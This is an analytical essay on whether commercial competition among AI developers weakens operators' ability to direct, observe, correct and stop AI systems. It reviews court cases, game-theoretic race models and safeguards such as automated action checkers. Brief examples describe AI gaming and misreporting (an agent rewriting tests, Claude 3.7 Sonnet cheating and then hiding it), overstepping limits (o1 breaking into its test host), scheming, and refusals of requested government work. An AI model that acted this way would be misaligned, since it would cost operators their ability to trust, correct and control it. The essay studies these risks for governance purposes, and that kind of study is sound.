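# Competition among AI developers and the loss of operator control: the arguments and the evidence

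## What does it mean to say that competition erodes control over AI systems?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other companies train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They compete for customers, staff, investors and the technical lead. A common worry in AI governance is that this competition pushes the companies, and the organisations that use their systems, to accept AI that people are less able to direct, monitor, correct or stop. This causal claim must be stated fairly precisely before evidence can count for or against it, because control could weaken for other reasons and could also survive intense competition.

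People in the industry already make a loose version of this claim to reporters. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations while trying to keep customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run). Insiders told Mills that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Others disagreed, pointing to the civil or criminal liability a company risks if its product is unsafe.

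### Four abilities

A developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides when and how to release it. An operator is the organisation responsible for running an AI system. A deployed system is one being used for real tasks. The operator is often a customer, but developers also use their own models in-house, sometimes before the public can use them. This is called internal deployment, and it makes the developer the operator too.

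Operator control is the operator's practical ability to direct an AI system, observe what it is doing, correct it, and stop it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list in its definition of loss of control, which concerns "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). That wording omits observation, which belongs on the list because an operator who cannot see what a system is doing will rarely know when to direct, correct, or stop it.

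A payroll software company, for example, might give a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code by itself) access to its live database. Each of the company's abilities to control the agent can weaken while the others stay intact.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent rewrites the test instead of fixing the code. This is reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score by means the designers did not intend. The engineer failed to direct the agent, but can still read in the log what it did, undo the change and switch the agent off.

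Now suppose two hundred copies of the agent work through the night and do exactly what people ask, but nobody reads the logs. People can still direct the agents and shut them off, but they no longer observe what the agents do. Mills notes that the leading models have also begun to show less of how they arrive at their answers, which would make the logs harder to follow even for a careful reader.

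People can notice a model's misbehaviour and still fail to correct it. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* relays a user's 2025 complaint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, cheated on coding tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. A customer can stop using the model, but the behaviour comes from training, and instructions can change only limited parts of it.

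Unlike the other kinds of control, the ability to stop a system can weaken without any technical change. Any administrator at the payroll company can revoke the agent's password in a minute. But if the agent now runs the Friday payments and the staff who knew the old procedure have left, nobody dares to revoke it, because thousands of people would go unpaid.

### Whose control?

The four abilities can be split between organisations. A developer shapes a model in training and writes the terms of use, while a customer chooses the tasks and grants the permissions. If they want different things from the system, more control for one can mean less for the other.

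The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that illustrates this well. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth then designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised suppliers out of sensitive government systems.

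The Pentagon and Anthropic had different fears about control. A Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and the company thought that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended if it were used for surveillance.

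The California court found that the government had no evidence for the fear expressed in the memo, and that Anthropic's account of the technology was undisputed. That account divides the four abilities roughly as follows.

| Ability | The Pentagon, as operator | Anthropic, as developer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Chooses the tasks and writes the prompts | Shaped the model in training; holds contract limits that it cannot enforce technically |
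| Observe | Runs the model on its own or its contractors' systems | Cannot see the prompts |
| Correct | Tests each new model and can reject it | Can train a replacement, but cannot alter a model already in use |
| Stop | Can withdraw the model | Cannot shut it down |

Even the Pentagon's power to stop had a practical limit. Its own order gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

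A month later the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, on a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, objected that any contractor willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would now count as a risk, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting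 Anthropic. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still unresolved on November 20, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The two courts disagreed about the law, but their accounts of the facts are compatible. Anthropic cannot remotely control a model that runs inside Pentagon systems, though the way it trained the model still influences how the model behaves there.

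Hegseth's remark about other vendors brought competition into the dispute. Anthropic's competitors had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and a buyer with alternatives can press a developer to drop its limits. But the Pentagon also imposed a penalty that no ordinary customer could, so the case is a poor measure of market pressure. It also complicates the claim that competition reduces control, since the Pentagon was demanding more control for itself. Dropping the two limits would let the Pentagon, as operator, give Claude more kinds of orders, but in the work where Anthropic thought Claude least likely to carry them out properly. Whether the Pentagon would have gained any control therefore depends on whether Amodei was right about the model.

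In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that made it less useful for some AI research. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the company as saying that the safeguards would alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a light form of retraining, and that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its replies to serve its maker's goals. Researchers protested, and Goldman (2026) reported the day after the release that Anthropic had backed down. While the policy was in force, Anthropic was directing the model in a way that its customers could not observe.

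The claim that competition erodes control over AI systems is specifically about the operator's control. A developer that gives up some control over how a customer uses a model has not necessarily weakened the operator's control.

### Four links

Stated in full, the claim is a chain.

1. Rivals create pressure: a developer expects to lose customers, revenue, staff or its lead if it is slower or more cautious than the others. This fails if customers would stay regardless, or if caution wins business. The second possibility is the "race to the top", in which competitors copy one another's safety practices because buyers, staff or the public reward them.
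2. Pressure changes decisions: the developer releases earlier, tests less or gives its agents wider permissions than it otherwise would. This fails if it would have done the same with no rivals, and a monopolist likes early revenue too. It also fails if the law rules out the risky option, or if the company absorbs the pressure elsewhere, for instance by cutting prices.
3. Those decisions produce less controllable systems: at least one of the four abilities gets weaker. This fails if the company saved its time on tests that never told anyone much, or if operators make up the difference with their own logging and permission checks.
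4. The operator in fact loses control: the system does something outside the operator's limits and nothing catches it in time. This fails if backups, access rules and alert engineers keep holding.

The same chain of events can start with the customer. For example, a payroll company may give its AI agent broader permissions because other payroll companies have done so, even if the developer advised against it.

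The claim is true only if all four links hold. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 41% of the time. Evidence for one link also does little to support the others. When a developer drops a safeguard and cites its rivals, that is evidence that pressure affects decisions, but the safeguard may never have done anything. An agent wrecking a database shows that an operator lost control, but doesn't by itself show why.

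For the last link, *The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a definition strict enough to check against records. In each state of the environment, the operator has authorised a certain set of actions. Control is lost if the agent takes an action outside that set, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Under this definition, an agent that tries to delete the payroll database but is stopped by a permission check has not escaped control.

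This definition is useful because nobody needs to guess at the agent's intentions. But an operator who authorises everything can never lose control under it, because no action lies outside the authorised set, and handing over authority is one of the main things that competition might cause. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes "passive" loss of control, a category from the International AI Safety Report, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or strong trust in its judgement. The payroll company that no longer dares to switch off its agent is approaching passive loss of control, yet its records may contain no unauthorised actions.

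### Two rival explanations

Even when operators have clearly lost control, competition may not be the cause. One test is whether a single developer with no rivals would have built a system just as hard to control. Two explanations for the loss of control imply that it would have.

One explanation for poor control over AI systems is that control is technically hard, with or without competition. MIRI, a research and advocacy group that favours a halt to the AI race, argues that developers grow modern models through automated training, understand the results poorly, and have to fix problems by trial and error. Its best example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. After xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. Musk said that adjusting the system prompt, the standing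 instructions that a model receives before the user's words, had not worked, and he attributed the problem to something deeper in the model. xAI had no obvious gain from Grok's behaviour and a strong incentive to control it, but did not know how.

That counts against the claim that developers could control their systems but choose not to make the effort. It does not rule out competition as a cause. MIRI picked its examples to make a case, and they come from companies that are competing intensely, so they cannot show whether an unhurried developer would have found the fault before release. Technical difficulty may even make competition matter more, because developers would gain little by neglecting control if it were easy.

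The other explanation is that more capable systems have more ways to go wrong. MIRI recounts a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 in which the target server failed to start. A weaker model might have given up, but o1 scanned its surroundings, found a way into the program that hosted the whole test, and got the answer from there. MIRI also cites Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, which found more scheming in more capable models.

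Capability is therefore a confounder, a third factor that could produce the pattern people attribute to competition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect capabilities to keep rising while economic incentives push AI into higher-stakes work, with wider permissions and more means of acting on the world. If both happen, incidents and competition will rise together even if competition causes none of the incidents.

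Capability is a difficult confounder because competition may itself speed up capability gains. Some of the damage done by more capable systems would then be an effect of competition, even if no safeguard was weakened. Comparing only equally capable models would miss that effect, while ignoring capability altogether would attribute too much of the damage to competition.

### How bad, and for how long?

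People use "loss of control" for events that have little in common. One is a single failure, such as when an AI payroll agent deletes a database table and an engineer restores it the next day. Another is a lasting decline in control, in which the company reads fewer of the agent's logs each quarter and grants it wider permissions, while fewer staff could do the work by hand. This decline may go on for years without a visible accident. A third is an irreversible loss, from which nobody can recover.

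Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control covers only permanent and maximally severe harm, such as human extinction. A slow decline in control fits none of these categories well because it is a condition, not an event. It is closer to what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability that a malfunction could set off a loss of control. They expect some malfunctions to persist even if researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend.

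Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be hard to reverse. The International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control", while the EU's code has no such condition. If an operator tried for a day before managing to shut down an agent, the incident might meet the EU's definition but fall well short of the report's.

The argument from competition applies most naturally to a lasting decline in control, because commercial pressure affects many small decisions about testing, permissions and staffing. A single failure is weak evidence of such a decline, since careful operators have accidents too. A rising failure rate among comparable systems would be better evidence. Irreversible loss of control on the scale of Stix and colleagues' strict category has never happened, so the argument that competition makes it more likely must rest on models and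 on inference from milder failures.

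## What do formal models of an AI race predict, and what do they assume?

Economists and philosophers have written mathematical models of an AI race. Each model reduces the race to a few quantities, such as a developer's lead, its effort on safety and the value of winning. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no developer can gain by changing only its own. Nobody can test these models against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. But they show what one must assume to conclude that rivalry makes developers less careful, and some of those assumptions are easier to accept than others.

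### The leader and the runner-up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, still cited by later authors, in which several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

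A developer that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives every developer 0. A developer that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity can measure how much it loses when a rival wins, rather than any personal hostility.

Take two developers that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader would like to win as safely as possible, but if it is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by being less careful. To overtake a leader at safety level s, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s. Overtaking therefore pays when

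s − Δ > s(1 − e), or, rearranged, s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety to at most Δ/e without tempting the runner-up. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by dropping to s = 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, but it would gain nothing because standing aside has the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader chooses s = 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Doubling the lead while keeping enmity at 0.5 would have the same effect.

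Both developers end up worse off than if both had been completely safe. In the first example, complete safety would give the leader a payoff of 1 and the runner-up 0.5, but in equilibrium they expect 0.4 and 0.2. Complete safety would not last, because the runner-up could win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider developers that know less about each other. They draw each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

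| What each developer knows | Two developers, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five developers, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two developers, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when developers do not know anyone's capability. A developer that knows a rival is right behind it also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When enmity is high, knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous case, but the last column shows an exception at low enmity. The bottom row is probably closest to the situation of developers today, because they can compare released models on public benchmarks, although they can still hide unreleased models.

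### More developers

The table also shows that risk rises with the number of developers. When nobody knows anyone's capability, cutting safety raises a developer's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger matters to that developer only if it would have won anyway, and with n developers, the chance of that is 1/n. Each developer therefore takes less care when it has more rivals.

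As an exception, adding developers can lower the chance of disaster when each developer knows only its own capability. Only developers that know they are weak then take large risks, and a weak developer seldom beats many rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two developers to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limit on each firm's resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In the model, resources that a firm spends on reaching AGI sooner can't be spent on making it safe. If the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

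They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

A firm can rationally try to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody did. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, a catastrophe is a loss of 400 for every firm, and AGI has a 30% chance of causing one, whoever builds it. Building it has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, so each firm would prefer that nobody did. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −120, while a firm that joins with an even chance of winning expects −85.

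The argument holds only if the rival would go ahead whether or not the firm did. If staying out made the remaining firms slower and more careful, a firm might do better to stay out.

The critical number also matters for policies that restrict computing power. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk when many firms compete, but can lower the risk when there are few, because each firm can do more safety work. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk if only two or three firms were racing.

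### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much faster rival developers go than they would under a limit that binds all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

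The developers go faster than they would together choose to for two reasons. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is that each wants to arrive before the others because an earlier arrival improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. The second, the hazard externality, is that each ignores part of the danger it creates, since a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three.

Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted the delay. V is how much that month lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period, r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of developers, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. κ is the contest's sensitivity, or how strongly arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning.

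Under a common rule nobody gains or loses ground, so the industry accepts the month if V is at least r. A racing developer counts only V/N of the benefit. It gives up r, and it also gives up some of its chance at the prize, worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N, it accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which is 33 times the 0.25% that a common rule would require.

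| Situation in Gan's baseline | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
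| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The figures in the first row are inputs to the model, not predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50%. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each developer's computing power doubles every six months whatever else happens. Computing power therefore grows nearly 3,000-fold over the 69 months, which lets developers get through the takeoff period while using 0.06% of their computing power for capability research. If a common rule also discouraged people from building data centres, the period would be longer.

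How much of the extra risk comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule's 6%. If each developer must first count all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the last 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average is 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger force.

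More basically, these shares should not be treated as measurements, because Gan chose κ so that racing developers would pick the assumed 50%. At that speed, the forces in the model must add up to 8.3% a month. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75%, and the contest's 7.5% is the remainder. Any other reason for developers to hurry would also be counted in the contest's share.

Developers might, for instance, spend heavily on capability research because they think catastrophe is unlikely, and they might spend just as much without rivals. An outsider who fitted Gan's model to their behaviour using a higher estimate of the danger than theirs would attribute much of that spending to competition. If the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but those are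 overall estimates, and Gan reasonably expects the probability to be higher if developers go through the takeoff period at full speed.

Gan also calculates the effect of unilateral restraint, where one developer slows down and the others remain free to respond. If one of the three adopts the common rule's share of 0.06%, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction if the same limit bound all three. If the developer instead cuts its research to 10%, it achieves 30% of the reduction that a common 10% limit would.

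UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which competitors slow down too when a firm credibly commits to moving slowly and investing in safety. Gan finds that rivals may either slow down or speed up in response to a small slowdown, so even the direction of their response is hard to predict without knowing what the winner would get. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer has at stake apart from the prize, and speed up if it is worth less. In the baseline case, the prize is worth exactly three times that stake.

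Safety rules alone have a limited effect in Gan's model. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing developers put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls but not speed, not to slow the race.

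### When racing sustains itself

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 to 1, while safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed g. The model assumes no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety can handle. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it never becomes less likely as the firm moves further above the level.

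The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to keep capability level with safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. A firm that paces while its rival races loses a larger amount of profit growth, (1 − g)α, compared with racing too.

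These two amounts are the cutoffs in the main theorem, which compares them with the hazard of racing:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profits outweigh the danger even when both firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. Permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

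Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and a hazard of 0.9. A leader that slows until its rival catches up, then has to race again because the rival never stopped, earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit. Racing from the beginning earns 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so the leader races. But if both firms started level and paced themselves forever, each would earn 0.40. Two pairs of firms with identical technology and risks could therefore behave differently, one pair racing and the other pacing itself, because their expectations of their rivals differed.

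Faster progress on safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. None of them helps much if capability is already far ahead of safety when the game starts. Safety would then take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing, even when the hazard is in the highest range.

An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), compares two rival firms with a monopolist. It assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it. The rivals always take the technology at least as far as the monopolist would, but if each can see immediately when the other stops, they may go little or no further. The rivals' limit is the same as the monopolist's whenever a firm's percentage gain from its own progress does not depend on how advanced its rival is.

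The models differ on whether a single developer with no rivals would build something just as dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin* it might, because a better product earns a monopolist more money too. In Gan's model it would not. With N = 1, the racing condition becomes V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule, so a lone developer would spend the same 0.06% on capability research.

The two models differ on this because developers in Gan's model are paid only at the end and earn nothing from customers along the way. A developer without rivals therefore has little reason to hurry. Real developers sell their models as they go, and their investors would want revenue with or without competitors, so Gan's model probably overstates how patient a monopolist would be.

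### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues find that information is mostly harmful, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it is mostly helpful. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see how fast their rivals are moving and can respond, so each knows that its rivals will notice if it speeds up.

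In the September paper, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, and rivals see only the deployed model. If a firm secretly switches from pacing to racing, it builds a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone can respond, where L is the delay. With a delay of six months and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. When the hazard is in the middle range and has an upper limit below the higher cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

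So a long period of internal deployment makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting METR, an outside group that measures what AI models can do, follow their research.

However, better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm suspects its rival is the type that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race until disaster. In that case, faster monitoring can at first make an early stop harder, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when monitoring is faster still.

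Publishing research would go further than letting rivals monitor it. Gan considers developers that publish every capability finding immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so they have no race to win. Each developer's research also advances all the others and raises the danger from all of them, so each developer takes the full hazard into account. Without these two reasons to go too fast, the developers slow to the pace of the common rule.

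Real open releases share much less than they would if developers published every finding on the day it was made. The makers of open-weight models release the files of a finished model, and developers usually publish research after a delay and keep some of it private. The delay and the secrecy each bring back part of the incentive to race. Gan also leaves out that findings would reach foreign rivals.

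### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Hassabis described what is often called a trust game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will not. An agreement needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would like to break it even if the other keeps it, but in a trust game it may be enough for each side to see that the other is complying. The executives' remarks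 are weak evidence for a trust game, because executives give up nothing by promising a pause on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

Gan's race has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, since each developer would gain by speeding up if the others kept to the common rule's pace. This result depends partly on his assumption that developers choose a speed only once, so nobody can threaten to resume racing if a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh allow that threat in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and find that pacing can last whenever both firms prefer it to racing and can see each other's progress. If development is hidden for too long, the prisoner's dilemma returns, because each firm would gain by cheating even though both would still prefer pacing to racing.

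At a low hazard, the race in the model is neither kind of game. Each firm is better off when both race than when both pace, so they face no dilemma. The public might still want them to slow down, because the model includes only the firms' profits.

Much of the argument over the prisoner's dilemma concerns states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas, and put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. If the states are about level and fear losing the race more than a catastrophe, both race. This case includes the prisoner's dilemma. As the cost of a catastrophe rises, each state comes to prefer a mutual pause but still races if it expects the other to. At a high enough cost, each pauses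 whatever the other does. In another case, a clear leader pauses while the laggard races on, hoping to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a mutual pause looks limited at present, but argue that one becomes more likely as people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. RAND, the American policy research organisation, however, concluded from its own model of the race between states that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers use sliders to enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom. This is sensible because the answer depends on those estimates.

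The case for a trust game is weaker for companies than for states. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can lose far more in a catastrophe than it would gain by winning, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models a company loses only its future profits. The people who run companies presumably also want to stay alive, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took some of the wider losses into account. But a developer that considers only its profits has less to lose from a catastrophe than the public does, and so has less reason to hold back even if its rivals would.

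### Releasing too early or too late

These models are mostly about how fast developers do research. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) instead models the decision to release a system. Two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it privately and decide later. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, but an unsafe system can cause great harm, and the firm pays for only part of that harm.

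Suppose two firms could each learn for certain, through private testing, whether their AI system is safe, and that releasing now loses money on average. Together they would earn most by waiting, but each may still release at once to secure a larger share of the market. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the other does or might. Such a race is more likely when the two systems are similar. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is likely to face a successful rival that has already taken much of the market. Sometimes both waiting and both releasing are equilibria, and firms release only because they fear missing out.

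Competition can also delay release. If tests are poor and the systems are similar, each firm can learn most by letting the other release first and watching what happens. Both may then wait even though their joint profits would be higher if both released. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms in the model go from releasing too early to releasing too late. When that chance is higher still, neither firm releases at first, with or without competition. A cautious developer may therefore be waiting to learn from a rival's release rather than putting safety above profit.

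### The step from safety to control

None of these models describes how an operator loses control. Armstrong and colleagues assume that disaster becomes more likely as a developer takes fewer precautions, and they represent safety as a single number, s. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety. Gan comes closest to describing loss of control, since he names it as one form of catastrophe and separates the danger of using a capable model from the danger of training a stronger one. But he too puts both into a formula for the hazard, in which safety knowledge reduces them by the same proportion.

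The models can therefore support the claim that rivals create pressure and that this pressure changes developers' decisions. They assume that those decisions make systems less controllable and that operators lose control as a result. If a developer saved time on safety by skipping tests that never caught anything, s would not have changed, but the model would not show this.

None of these models includes an operator separate from the developer. No customer sets permissions, reads logs or keeps a backup, so nobody else can prevent a developer's mistake from leading to disaster. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci do include one form of control. They let a firm withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, and assume that the system then does no further harm. But this assumes that the system can be stopped, and a payroll company that depends on its AI agent may no longer be able to do that in practice.

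The race models treat a safety failure only as a single catastrophe, so they leave out a gradual decline in control. They also treat safety only as something that slows developers down or uses up resources. In these models, customers never pay more for a system because it is easier to control. If they did, a developer in Armstrong and colleagues' race might raise its score by taking more care, and the runner-up would have much less to gain from cutting corners.

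## By what steps could commercial incentives make a system harder to control?

The race models assume that a developer under pressure builds a less safe system. Explaining how that might happen requires showing how particular commercial decisions could weaken the ability to direct, observe, correct or stop a system. The developer makes some of these decisions, and the customer that runs the system makes others. Most of them save money, which complicates the argument, because a company without rivals also wants to save money.

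### Before release

Testing delays release, and a developer stands to lose more business from a delay when a rival is about to release. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes files once in every 10,000 tasks, and its developer can run 10,000 test tasks a week. Three weeks of testing have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, but one week has only a 63% chance. If the developer misses it, customers can direct the agent less reliably than they think. The fault is also harder to correct later, because customers will have built products around the agent.

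The developer could fit all the tests into one week by using three times as many chips, but it would have to take them from serving customers or training the next model. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over the next five years. Developers have to earn a profit on that spending, so computing power for safety work competes with uses that bring in revenue sooner. Extra chips would also shorten only part of the delay, since people still have to understand a fault, retrain the model and test it again.

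Safeguards continue to use computing power after a system is released. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built an automated checker that judges an agent's risky actions before they run. Cursor wanted a small model because a slow or expensive one would hold up the agent. But the models that reasoned least were not always faster, because they could waste time on cases they did not understand. Cost pressure therefore limited how good the checker could be, but did not favour the worst checker.

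Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar checker. In August 2026 the company stopped charging most subscribers for the computing the checker uses, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic took on the cost of a safeguard, but the safeguard also makes the product easier to sell, because customers can leave the agent to work for longer.

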